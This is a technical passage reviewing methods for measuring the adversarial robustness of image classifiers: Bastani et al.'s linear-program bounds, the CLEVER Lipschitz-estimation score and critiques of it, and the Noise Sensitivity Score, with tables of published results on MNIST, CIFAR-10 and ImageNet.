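Both statistics depend on the minimal distortion of each image, which the team computed by writing the network as a list of constraints. Convolutional and fully connected layers output weighted sums, so each of their outputs gives one linear equation. Most convolutional networks of the time used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear part, which turns a number z into a = max(0, z). Each ReLU adds the constraint that either z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z ≥ 0 and a = z. A last group of inequalities requires the logit of a chosen wrong label to be at least as large as every other logit. An image satisfies all the constraints exactly when the network gives it that label, so the satisfying image closest to the original is the nearest error with that label.

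The either-or choices make the exact search intractable. A network with N units allows up to 2^N combinations of choices, which for only 100 units is about 10³⁰. (Complete verification methods search these combinations more cleverly, but the cost still limits them to fairly small networks.)

Bastani and colleagues settle every choice in advance. They run the network on the original image, record which units are on, and require each unit to stay in that state:

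$$z_j(x_0)>0:\ \ z_j\ge 0,\ a_j=z_j;\qquad\quad z_j(x_0)\le 0:\ \ z_j\le 0,\ a_j=0.$$

(The paper swaps the two outputs in this step, though its general description of a ReLU has them right.) The images that satisfy these conditions form the linear region of x₀, a convex set within which every logit is a linear function of the pixel values. Minimising t while requiring every pixel change to lie between −t and t gives the smallest ℓ∞ change within the region that produces the wrong label. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

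Two shortcuts save time. The team solves the program only for the label with the second-highest logit. They also first solve it with only the equations, then add the inequalities the solution violates and solve again. The second shortcut doesn't change the answer, and it reduced the time per image on a small MNIST network from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

Any solution to the linear program is a real adversarial example, because the program searches only a region where the network is exactly linear. Its distance from the original input is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distortion, and the measured frequency is a lower bound on the true frequency. DeepFool's steps, by contrast, can leave the region where its linear approximation is exact.

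### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments use an ε of 20/255, or about 0.078. On MNIST, the team used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to compare the linear program with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, known as L-BFGS after the optimisation routine it uses. They then fine-tuned LeNet by adding adversarial examples from one of the two methods to the training images and training further at a lower learning rate, and repeated the procedure once.

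| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 0.049 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 0.049 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 0.046 |

On the original LeNet, the linear program found errors within ε for more than five times as many images as L-BFGS did. The one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues found an error for only one image out of 10,000, which would make the network seem almost perfectly robust to anyone relying on that attack.

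Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples reduced the adversarial frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by only about a fortieth when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the attack, learning to resist the particular examples L-BFGS finds while most other nearby errors remained.

The 5.03% for their own network is open to the same suspicion, because it comes from the method that supplied the network's training examples. L-BFGS provides an independent figure, which fell from 1.32% to 1.12%, or by 20 test images. This is a smaller gain than the linear program suggests. The two kinds of training example also differed in how strongly the network had to favor the wrong label. To survive rounding to whole pixel levels, the linear-program examples had to give the wrong label a logit lead of 3. The team required a lead of only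 0.15 from L-BFGS, because it found far fewer examples when the required lead was larger. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from training on more confident errors.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a 23-layer network-in-network with an accuracy of 91.3%. Its adversarial frequency was 61.5% and its severity 0.011 (2.82 of the 255 pixel levels), which means that a barely visible change could cause many photos to be misclassified. Fine-tuning reduced the frequency only to 59.6%, though it raised the severity to 0.015. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor, or 28 to 42 hours for the full test set.

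Even 61.5% is probably a large underestimate. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports that perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.2 reduced a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet's accuracy from 96% to 7%. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, changes each one by less than 0.004, about a twentieth of the ε that Bastani's team allowed. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

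### Errors outside the linear region

A network with one pixel value and one unit is enough to show how the method misses errors. Let the margin over the only rival be

$$m(x)=1-5\max(0,\,x-0.2),$$

and let the image be x = 0. The unit receives −0.2 and is off, so the linear program requires it to stay off, which limits the search to x ≤ 0.2. The margin is exactly 1 throughout that region, and no image in it has the wrong label. The program has no solution, and the image counts as robust at every ε. Beyond 0.2 the unit switches on, the margin drops by 5 for each unit of x, and it reaches zero at 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker succeeds on an image that adds nothing to the measured frequency.

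Bastani's team chose the linear region because they expected most errors to lie there, since Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this expectation with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one linear region to the next. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an image to its one-step adversarial example crossed many regions, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients along this line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. On three CIFAR-10 networks, a line from an all-black picture to a photo crossed about 2,600 to 14,000 regions on average.

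These counts seem hard to reconcile with a linear program that found errors inside a single region for 61.5% of CIFAR-10 photos. Each region is probably very narrow in most directions and much longer in a few, which would explain both results. A one-step attack moves in a direction fixed in advance, but the linear program can choose one that crosses no boundary. The error it finds in that direction may not be the nearest.

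The obvious remedy is to solve the program in many regions. Croce and Hein (2018) did this for ℓ2 distances in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. They picked random points near the best adversarial example so far and searched the region around each, up to 1,531 regions per image. On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 units, comparison with exact solutions showed that they had found the true minimum for all 50 test images. DeepFool's changes were on average 12% and 14% longer than the minimum.

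The follow-up by Croce, Rauber and Hein extended the search to convolutional networks with up to 2.9 million units. For one MNIST network adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, the region search reduced accuracy to 3.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while the best of the other attacks reduced it only to 53.6%. On the largest CIFAR-10 networks, however, the search was never more than three percentage points better than an ordinary gradient attack with 1,000 random restarts. It was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics card for 500 images on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, compared with less than a minute for DeepFool.

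### What changes on an ImageNet network

Searching a single linear region becomes less effective as networks grow. Theorists first worried about depth because the largest possible number of regions is exponentially greater for deep networks than for shallow ones with equally many weights, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Reaching this maximum requires very special weights, though, and *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) points out that a deep network with narrow layers can even have fewer regions than a shallow one.

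Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured what happens in practice, using small fully connected MNIST networks. The number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training, far below the exponential limit. They also computed the ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest edge of its region,

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j(x_0)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x_0)\|_2},$$

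which has the same form as the distance to a flat decision boundary, with a unit's input in place of the margin. On average it lay between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N for a network with N units. With three layers of 64 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Depth therefore shrinks the regions mainly by adding units.

A convolutional network applies its filters at every position, so a larger image also means more units. A ResNet-32 has 303,104 ReLUs on 32 × 32 images, according to *Flash* (2024), and a ResNet-18 has almost 2 million on 64 × 64 images, according to *DeepShare* (2025). For ImageNet inputs, *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) counts 11.1 million convolution outputs in ResNet-50 and 22.6 million in ResNet-152. (The number of ReLUs is somewhat lower, because a ResNet adds some of these outputs together first.)

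If Hanin and Rolnick's rule held for ResNet-50, the nearest edge of the region would be about 0.0000001 away, though nobody has shown that the rule extends to such networks. SuperDeepFool found errors on ResNet-50 at a median ℓ2 distance of 0.09. Even if the estimate for the edge is a thousand times too small, the edge is still hundreds of times closer than that. The linear program could succeed only by finding a direction in which the region is unusually long.

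Larger images cause a further problem at a fixed ℓ∞ budget, because a linear approximation of the network probably covers a smaller part of the permitted changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested how well such an approximation predicts the loss of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, holding the ℓ∞ size of the change at 8/255 and varying its ℓ2 length. Its accuracy depended strongly on the ℓ2 length, in both standard and adversarially trained networks. The ε of 20/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet.

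The program's error may also differ between the networks under comparison. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer regions along the same line in robustly trained networks than in standard ones, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that adversarial training enlarges the regions around data points but not elsewhere. Larger regions would reduce the program's error on robust networks. But the nearest adversarial examples are also further away in these networks, by a factor of nine for the two ResNet-50s in the SuperDeepFool comparison, so the path to one could still cross as many regions as in a standard network. Without a check against a stronger attack, it is unclear which kind of network's robustness the program overstates more.

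Region size does not itself measure robustness. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) notes that a gradient can be stable over a wide area and still be large, in which case an error may be close. Region size and robustness do seem to be statistically linked. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) proves that the density of region boundaries near the data limits how much the output can vary there. It also cites experiments in which the number of regions near the data drops late in training as robustness improves, and the network becomes nearly constant within each region. Such a network resembles the one-unit example, and the linear program could find no errors on it, wherever they lie.

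Solving the program for only one rival label leaves out eight others on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 998 for ImageNet networks such as those in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The boundary with the second-highest-logit label is often close, but the nearest boundary can belong to another class, as in the wolf, husky and coyote example. Solving a program for every rival would remove this source of error, but even at the 10 to 15 seconds per program that the CIFAR-10 network needed, 999 programs would take about three to four hours per photo.

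An ImageNet program would be much larger than that, because every ReLU adds a constraint. In the form Bastani's team used, the program has roughly one coefficient for each multiplication in the network, or about 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, and each photo needs a new program. Substituting the layers into one another leaves only the pixel values as unknowns, but each of the 11.1 million constraints then has up to 150,528 coefficients. Together they would fill about 6.7 terabytes at four bytes each. Croce, Rauber and Hein avoided storing a matrix of this size by running the network forwards and backwards whenever their solver needed a product with it. Lee and colleagues needed the gradient of every unit to locate the edges of a region, and for a ResNet with 299 × 299 inputs they resorted to an estimate from a random sample.

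The method searches a network's linear regions, so it needs every layer to be linear or piecewise linear. Croce, Rauber and Hein had to replace a step that rescaled each image by its own standard deviation before they could attack their largest models. Some networks don't meet this requirement because ConvNeXt uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, and transformers such as Swin-L multiply activations together. For these networks, a linear program could only approximate the network, and its solutions would no longer be guaranteed to be adversarial examples.

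### What outlasted the linear program

Bastani and colleagues warned that a robustness measure should not depend on the attack that produced the training examples, and this warning has held up better than their algorithm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already seen a similar effect after retraining on one-step examples, but Bastani's team made it a general requirement. Independence alone isn't enough, since the one-step attack hadn't produced the training examples for either fine-tuned LeNet, yet it had found only one error among 10,000 images on the original network.

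They also plotted frequency against ε, and the plot shows that which of the two fine-tuned networks does better depends on ε. When frequency is measured with L-BFGS, the network trained on L-BFGS examples has a slightly lower frequency at ε = 20/255, but the one trained on linear-program examples has a lower frequency at smaller ε. Subtracting each frequency from 1 gives a plot very close to a robustness curve.

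## CLEVER and the estimation of local steepness

DeepFool and the linear program give only upper bounds on the minimal distortion. A lower bound requires knowing how fast the margin can fall anywhere near the image. In 2018, Weng and colleagues used this idea to build a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). They presented it as the first attack-free score that works on any neural classifier, including large ImageNet networks.

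### From steepness to a safe distance

Let c be the predicted class, j a rival, and g(x) the margin between their logits. Suppose that g never changes by more than L per unit of distance within a ball of radius R around the image x₀. The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. A change δ that stays inside the ball can lower the margin by at most L times its own length:

$$g(x_0+\delta)\ \ge\ g(x_0)-L\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

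The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L, so no smaller change lets class j overtake class c. Covering every rival means taking the smallest of these distances:

$$\beta=\min\Big\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j},\ R\Big\},\qquad L_j=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_q .$$

The bound is capped at R because L limits the slope only inside the ball. The norm orders p and q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 changes are paired with the gradient's ℓ2 norm, and ℓ∞ changes with the sum of its entries' absolute values.

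The formula for the safe distance is the same as for DeepFool's first step, except that it divides the margin by the gradient's greatest length anywhere in the ball instead of its length at the image. With a margin of 1.2, a gradient of length 4 at the image and a maximum length of 6 in the ball, DeepFool's first step is 0.3 and the safe distance is 0.2.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) had already proved this guarantee for smooth networks. Hein and Andriushchenko also chose the best R for each image, since a larger ball raises the cap but can also increase L. They used a local constant because a good classifier is nearly flat within a class and changes sharply between classes, and a global constant reflects those sharp changes even for images far from them. Their local limits on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the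 global ones.

They had difficulty computing L. They derived a provable upper bound on it, but only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older kind of classifier. With more layers, they would have had to follow almost every path through the network separately.

Weng et al. extended the guarantee to ReLU networks, whose gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between linear regions. A straight line between two images crosses only finitely many boundaries, so each segment between crossings can be handled separately in the proof. For deep networks, they then estimated the local Lipschitz constant L instead of proving an upper bound on it.

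### Estimating the largest gradient

The procedure handles one image and one rival class at a time. It draws 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the gradient of the margin at each, and keeps the largest norm. It repeats this 500 times, producing 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.

Even the largest of these probably falls short of the true maximum, so the team extrapolated with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any distribution as the number of draws grows, the distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

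$$G(y)=\exp\Big\{-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\Big\}\ \text{ for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\ \text{ for } y\ge a .$$

Here b sets the spread, c (no longer a class) sets the shape, and a is the end point, which no maximum can exceed. The team fitted this curve to the 500 maxima and used a as the estimate of L. If this estimate is too low, the score is always too high. Suppose the maxima in the example above run up to 5.6 and the fit puts a at 5.8. The score is then 1.2 / 5.8, or about 0.21, slightly more than the true safe distance of 0.2.

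A standard goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the Weibull curve for 93% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and target. This supports the curve's shape over the range of the observed maxima, but the end point lies beyond that range. The theorem is also poorly suited to ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant within each linear region. The gradient norm can therefore take only finitely many values, as the paper's appendix proves for one hidden layer. With enough samples per batch, every maximum would equal the largest of those values, leaving no curve to fit. In practice, the extrapolation depends on how well the curve matches the maxima from batches of 1,024 samples.

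Sampling gradients still clearly improved on an older approach by Wood and Zhang (1996), which estimates L from the slopes between random pairs of points. On one MNIST network, the older approach gave an average safe distance of 9.6, although the C&W attack found errors at 2.0. A line between two random points almost never follows the steepest direction, whereas a gradient's norm is the slope in that direction.

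### Scores beside attack distances

Weng's team set the radius to 5 in every experiment. They used 500 test images for each small dataset and 100 for ImageNet. For each image, they targeted the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class. The ℓ2 columns below compare CLEVER with C&W, and the ℓ∞ column compares it with the iterative gradient sign attack. All figures are averages.

| Network | Runner-up, ℓ2: attack / CLEVER | Random target, ℓ2: attack / CLEVER | Random target, ℓ∞: attack / CLEVER |
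|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.13 / 1.38 | 1.83 / 1.43 | 0.173 / 0.072 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.50 / 0.99 | 2.01 / 1.23 | 0.264 / 0.088 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.40 / 1.58 | 1.92 / 2.57 | 0.238 / 0.187 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.024 / 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.023 / 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.012 / 0.002 |
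| Inception-v3 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.012 / 0.002 |
| MobileNet | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.010 / 0.002 |

On the three ImageNet networks, the average ℓ2 score is between 46% and 83% of the attack distance, which is close for a method that doesn't search for adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ scores are much further below the attack distances. The radius may be part of the reason, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 contains every possible image, so the constant estimated over it is hardly local.

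A lower bound cannot exceed the distance to any known adversarial example, but the CLEVER score often does. On Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance to the adversarial example found by the C&W attack for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up. The rates on ResNet-50 and MobileNet were at most 4%. These are minimum failure rates, because a better attack could only expose more cases. Weng's team anticipated this objection and said that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small.

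The score did worse on some small networks. In five of the 33 ℓ2 averages the team reported, the mean score was larger than the mean attack distance. On the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, it was more than twice as large for the runner-up class.

CLEVER didn't reliably rank the three ImageNet networks correctly, which a score can do even when its absolute values are wrong. It ranked ResNet-50 last for all three kinds of target, while C&W ranked it first for random targets and second for the other two. The attack distances are close together, so this disagreement is only weak evidence against the score.

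The bounded ReLU, an activation function that stops rising above a set limit, is a more worrying case. Its inventors proposed it as a defence. When Weng's team allowed any wrong label on MNIST, it raised the average CLEVER score from 0.72 to 0.83, and they concluded that it made the network more resilient. Yet the average C&W distance fell from 1.50 to 1.34. A bounded ReLU is flat at both ends, so many of the gradients sampled around an image are probably zero, and the sampled slopes understate how fast the margin can fall.

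### A thousand classes and 150,528 pixel values

On the team's graphics card, one batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so the full 500 batches take 42 and 74 minutes for a single image and a single target. To compute an untargeted score, the published algorithm repeats the calculation for every wrong label and keeps the lowest result. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, so an untargeted score would require 511 million gradients, or about 29 days per image for ResNet-50. The team computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

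They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, which would cut the 29 days to about three. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduces a much faster alternative score and reports that CLEVER takes 196 seconds per image on ResNet-50 and 331 on Inception-v3 with newer hardware.

Scoring only the runner-up takes less computation but misses any closer boundary with another class. Scoring every rival tends to give too low a result, because it takes the lowest of many noisy estimates. On the MNIST convolutional network, the average C&W distance was 1.50 both for the runner-up and for any wrong label, while the CLEVER score dropped from 0.99 to 0.72. The comparison is approximate because one average used 500 images and the other used 100. The downward bias would probably be stronger with 999 rivals instead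 of nine.

The number of pixel values creates a deeper difficulty. CLEVER draws its points uniformly from a ball, and in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. Shrinking the radius to 99.9% multiplies the volume by

$$0.999^{\,d}\approx 0.46\ (d=784),\qquad 0.05\ (d=3{,}072),\qquad 10^{-65}\ (d=150{,}528).$$

Every sample around an ImageNet photo is at a distance of almost exactly 5, but the errors are at distances below 1. Even on MNIST, the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 1 is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

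This distorts the estimate in two opposite ways. First, the ball is much too large. If the nearest error is 0.6 away, a ball of radius 1 is enough for the bound, and a larger ball can only add steeper slopes that are irrelevant to that error. If the denominator were the true maximum slope over the larger ball, the score would still be a valid lower bound, but smaller than necessary.

The other distortion makes the score too high. A random change of length 5 spread over 150,528 pixel values alters each by about 0.013, or three of the 255 levels, which is faint noise. It also typically moves the image only about 0.013 along any one fixed direction. To reach a random target on ResNet-50, C&W needed to move an average of 0.65 in a carefully chosen direction, about fifty times as far. The samples therefore measure the margin's slope at slightly noisy copies of the photo and give almost no information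 about its slope on the way to an error. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements on small networks suggest that the slope can change a lot along that path.

Taking more samples would not help much, however many were added, because a narrow steep region fills a negligible share of the ball. That the score barely changes between 50 and 500 batches is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy, since faint noise keeps producing similar gradients whether or not much larger ones exist elsewhere. A smaller radius would bring the samples closer to the photo, but most would still lie near the ball's surface, in random directions from the photo.

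### Checks against exact constants

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) made it possible to measure these errors directly, at least on tiny networks. The method encodes the gradient calculation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables (here, whether each ReLU is on) must be whole numbers. On networks with 60 hidden units that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, CLEVER's estimate of L within ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 was on average 37% below the exact value. An estimate that low makes the CLEVER score about 59% too high.

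Taking the largest of 1,000 sampled gradients gave an estimate 42% too low. CLEVER, which used 512 times as many gradients and a Weibull fit, reduced that shortfall by only five percentage points. On networks trained on artificial data with ten inputs, CLEVER's estimate was instead 28% too high. The direction of the error is too unpredictable to correct the score with a fixed factor.

The exact method took 69 seconds on average for the digit networks, compared with 21 for CLEVER, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Jordan and Dimakis also proved, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. This is a worst-case result, so a fast estimator may still do well on the networks people actually train, but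 it needs to be tested on them.

In another comparison with a method that gives proven limits, *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found CLEVER's estimates only about 1% too low on average. But at one point during the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER estimated the constant at 127, although its estimates at every other point were below 4. The proven limits showed that 127 was wrong, but nothing in CLEVER's own output indicated an error.

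### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a case in which the estimate fails completely. Take any fragile network and round each pixel value to one of 255 evenly spaced steps before it enters the network:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil 255\,x\rceil}{255}.$$

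Such fine rounding hardly affects the network's behavior, and the nearest misclassified inputs stay about as close as before. But h is a step function, flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point almost surely lands on a flat part, so all 512,000 gradients are zero, the estimate of L is zero, and CLEVER returns its highest possible score.

Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, because a defender of CLEVER could object that its theory never covered functions with jumps, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. The function with ramps has a finite constant, and by narrowing the ramps he could make the chance of sampling one as small as he liked.

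In high dimensions the ramps must be extremely narrow, because each pixel value in a sample could land on one. With 150,528 pixel values per sample and 512,000 samples, the expected number that land on a ramp falls below one only if the ramps fill less than about one part in 77 billion of each step. Networks normally use single-precision numbers, which can't represent a ramp this narrow, so on a computer it would be a jump again.

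Goodfellow also argues that every function on a digital computer behaves this way at a fine enough scale, because rounding makes it either constant or discontinuous. This matters in practice when a unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. The network then looks flat, and a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply and what it settles

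Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered with two additions to the method. One is a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient length b at the image itself and an estimate of the largest curvature a within the ball. (Curvature here means the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) If γ is the margin, then

$$g(x_0+\delta)\ge \gamma-b\|\delta\|-\tfrac12 a\|\delta\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}$$

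is a safe distance, again with a cap at R. A margin of 1.2, a gradient of length 4 and a curvature of 10 give 0.23. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the new scores averaged 0.026 for the runner-up and 0.036 for a random target, compared with 0.024 and 0.049 for the original version. C&W found errors at 0.101 and 0.264, so both versions lay far below the attack.

The second-order score doesn't answer Goodfellow's objection, because it also estimates the maximum curvature, a, from random samples. On a staircase function or a ReLU network, the curvature is zero at almost every sampled point. As a approaches zero, the formula approaches γ/b, the margin divided by the gradient norm, which is the length of DeepFool's first step and isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example.

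The other addition does address the staircase. It uses a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The image goes through the rounding step as usual, but the gradient is computed as if that step left the image unchanged. The team tested this on DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet photos, 200 batches of 1,024 samples and two input steps that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality.

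| Input step | Runner-up | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| C&W distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising sharply, and the team concluded that neither step makes the network more robust. This result was almost certain, because the corrected method measures the slopes of the unprotected network at slightly altered photos. The experiment confirms that the correction keeps these two steps from inflating CLEVER scores. It reports only one C&W distance per target, so it doesn't show how far the errors are from the photos once a step is in place.

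The repaired score isn't a lower bound either. Suppose the 3-bit step rounds a pixel value of 0.374 down to 0.25 but leaves 0.375 unchanged. If the margin is 0.4 and the network's slope in that pixel is 4, the repaired score is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. But raising the pixel by 0.001 moves the rounded value by 0.125 and the margin by 0.5, which is enough to change the label.

The team also defended CLEVER by pointing out that it works on logits, so it is unaffected by the saturated softmax that made DeepFool fail on distilled networks. In their first paper, distillation raised the untargeted MNIST score only from 0.72 to 0.87 and the C&W distance from 1.50 to 1.55, which supports this. They also described CLEVER as a tool for designers who know every step of their own network and can therefore replace an uninformative gradient.

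Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking might remove it. The reply provides a usable procedure for doing so, but his main objection still stands. Masking can also arise inside the trained weights, as it may have done with the bounded ReLU, and then there is no separate step to replace. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sided with him and described CLEVER as having "a soundness problem". *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), co-written by one of CLEVER's inventors, in effect agrees, stating that the CLEVER score is "not a certified local radius".

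### Rankings and present use

The comparison by Su and colleagues remains the broadest test of CLEVER on ImageNet. CLEVER scores fell as network accuracy rose, as did robustness measured by attacks, but CLEVER required so much computation that they could use only 100 images. Agreement on this trend is a weaker result than agreement on how individual networks rank.

GREAT Score reduces computation by not estimating the slope. It multiplies the lead in predicted probability by about 1.25 for each of 500 images from a generative model, then averages the results. Its rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.66 on 17 CIFAR-10 models from the public ranking. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by tuning the output layer to match C&W distances, but the score then depended on an attack. The correlation was 0.8 on five ImageNet models.

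Li and colleagues call their score a certified lower bound on the average distance to an error. Their proof bounds how much the average lead changes when the generator's random input shifts, not when the pixels change. A standard classifier that gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 and "husky" 0.03 would score 1.15 on that image, no matter how close its nearest error is. The reported correlations come only from models that already had some robustness, so they don't reveal this failure.

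CLEVER is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it as a ready-made function, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists it among current metrics, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard example of estimation by extreme values. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) provides an alternative for large networks, with proven upper bounds on L for AlexNet and VGG-16.

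Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the settings vary. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses CLEVER as a comparison score on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.1 and 100 samples per image, whereas the original settings were a radius of 5 and 512,000 samples. If scores are capped at the radius, as is usual, no image can score above 0.1, although misclassified inputs on MNIST are typically more than ten times as far from the original image. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the name "CLEVER score" for a different quantity, an average distance between samples in feature space, which involves neither a margin nor a gradient.

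## Scores from the slope of the output at the image

CLEVER is slow because it estimates the steepest slope in a whole ball around the image. Several faster scores use only the slopes or outputs at the image or at a few points near it. Their inventors presented them as metrics for large networks, and supported this mainly by showing that the scores agree with attack results.

### A gap and its closing speed

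The Noise Sensitivity Score of Agarwal and colleagues applies to attacks that choose one direction for each image and then move along it until the label changes. Let v be that direction (with length 1), t the predicted class, and y_k the loss the network would incur if class k were the correct label. The score is

$$\text{NSS}=\min_{j\ne t}\frac{y_j-y_t}{s_t-s_j},\qquad s_k=\nabla y_k\cdot v .$$

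The numerator is the gap in loss between rival class j and the predicted class, and the denominator is how fast that gap shrinks per unit of distance along v. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the class's probability, as it usually is, the gap equals the margin between the two logits. A margin of 1.2 that shrinks by 3 per unit gives a score of 0.4. DeepFool's first step divides the same margin by the length of the margin's gradient, say 4, and gives 0.3. The margin can't shrink faster than that in any direction, so the new score is never below DeepFool's first step, and it is well above it if the attack's direction is poor. If the gap doesn't shrink for any rival along v, the image gets a score of 100, although an attack in another direction might succeed.

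To score a network on a whole dataset, Agarwal's team took the n images with scores below 5 and computed the skewness of those scores:

$$\gamma=\frac{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}{n-2}\cdot\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^3}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\big)^{3/2}} .$$

Skewness is high when most scores are low and a few are much higher, which the team took as the sign of a fragile network. But skewness describes the shape of a distribution, not its position. The scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 have a skewness of 1.9. Dividing them by ten brings every error ten times closer but leaves the skewness at 1.9. Multiplying them by ten pushes the last score above the cut-off of 5, which excludes it, and the other three have a skewness of zero. Any link between skewness and distance therefore depends on the cut-off and on any regularities that trained networks share.

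The table gives the team's results for a one-step attack along the raw gradient at a noise level of 0.00117, about a thirteenth of the usual ImageNet budget.

| Network (dataset) | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 25.8% | 86.8% | 1.21 |
| DenseNet-161 (ImageNet) | 22.9% | 70.6% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 66.6% | 0.56 |
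| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 22.7% | 64.4% | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-40 (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 27.6% | 1.93 |
| VGG-13 (CIFAR-10) | 5.9% | 18.2% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 4.5% | 18.5% | 0.89 |

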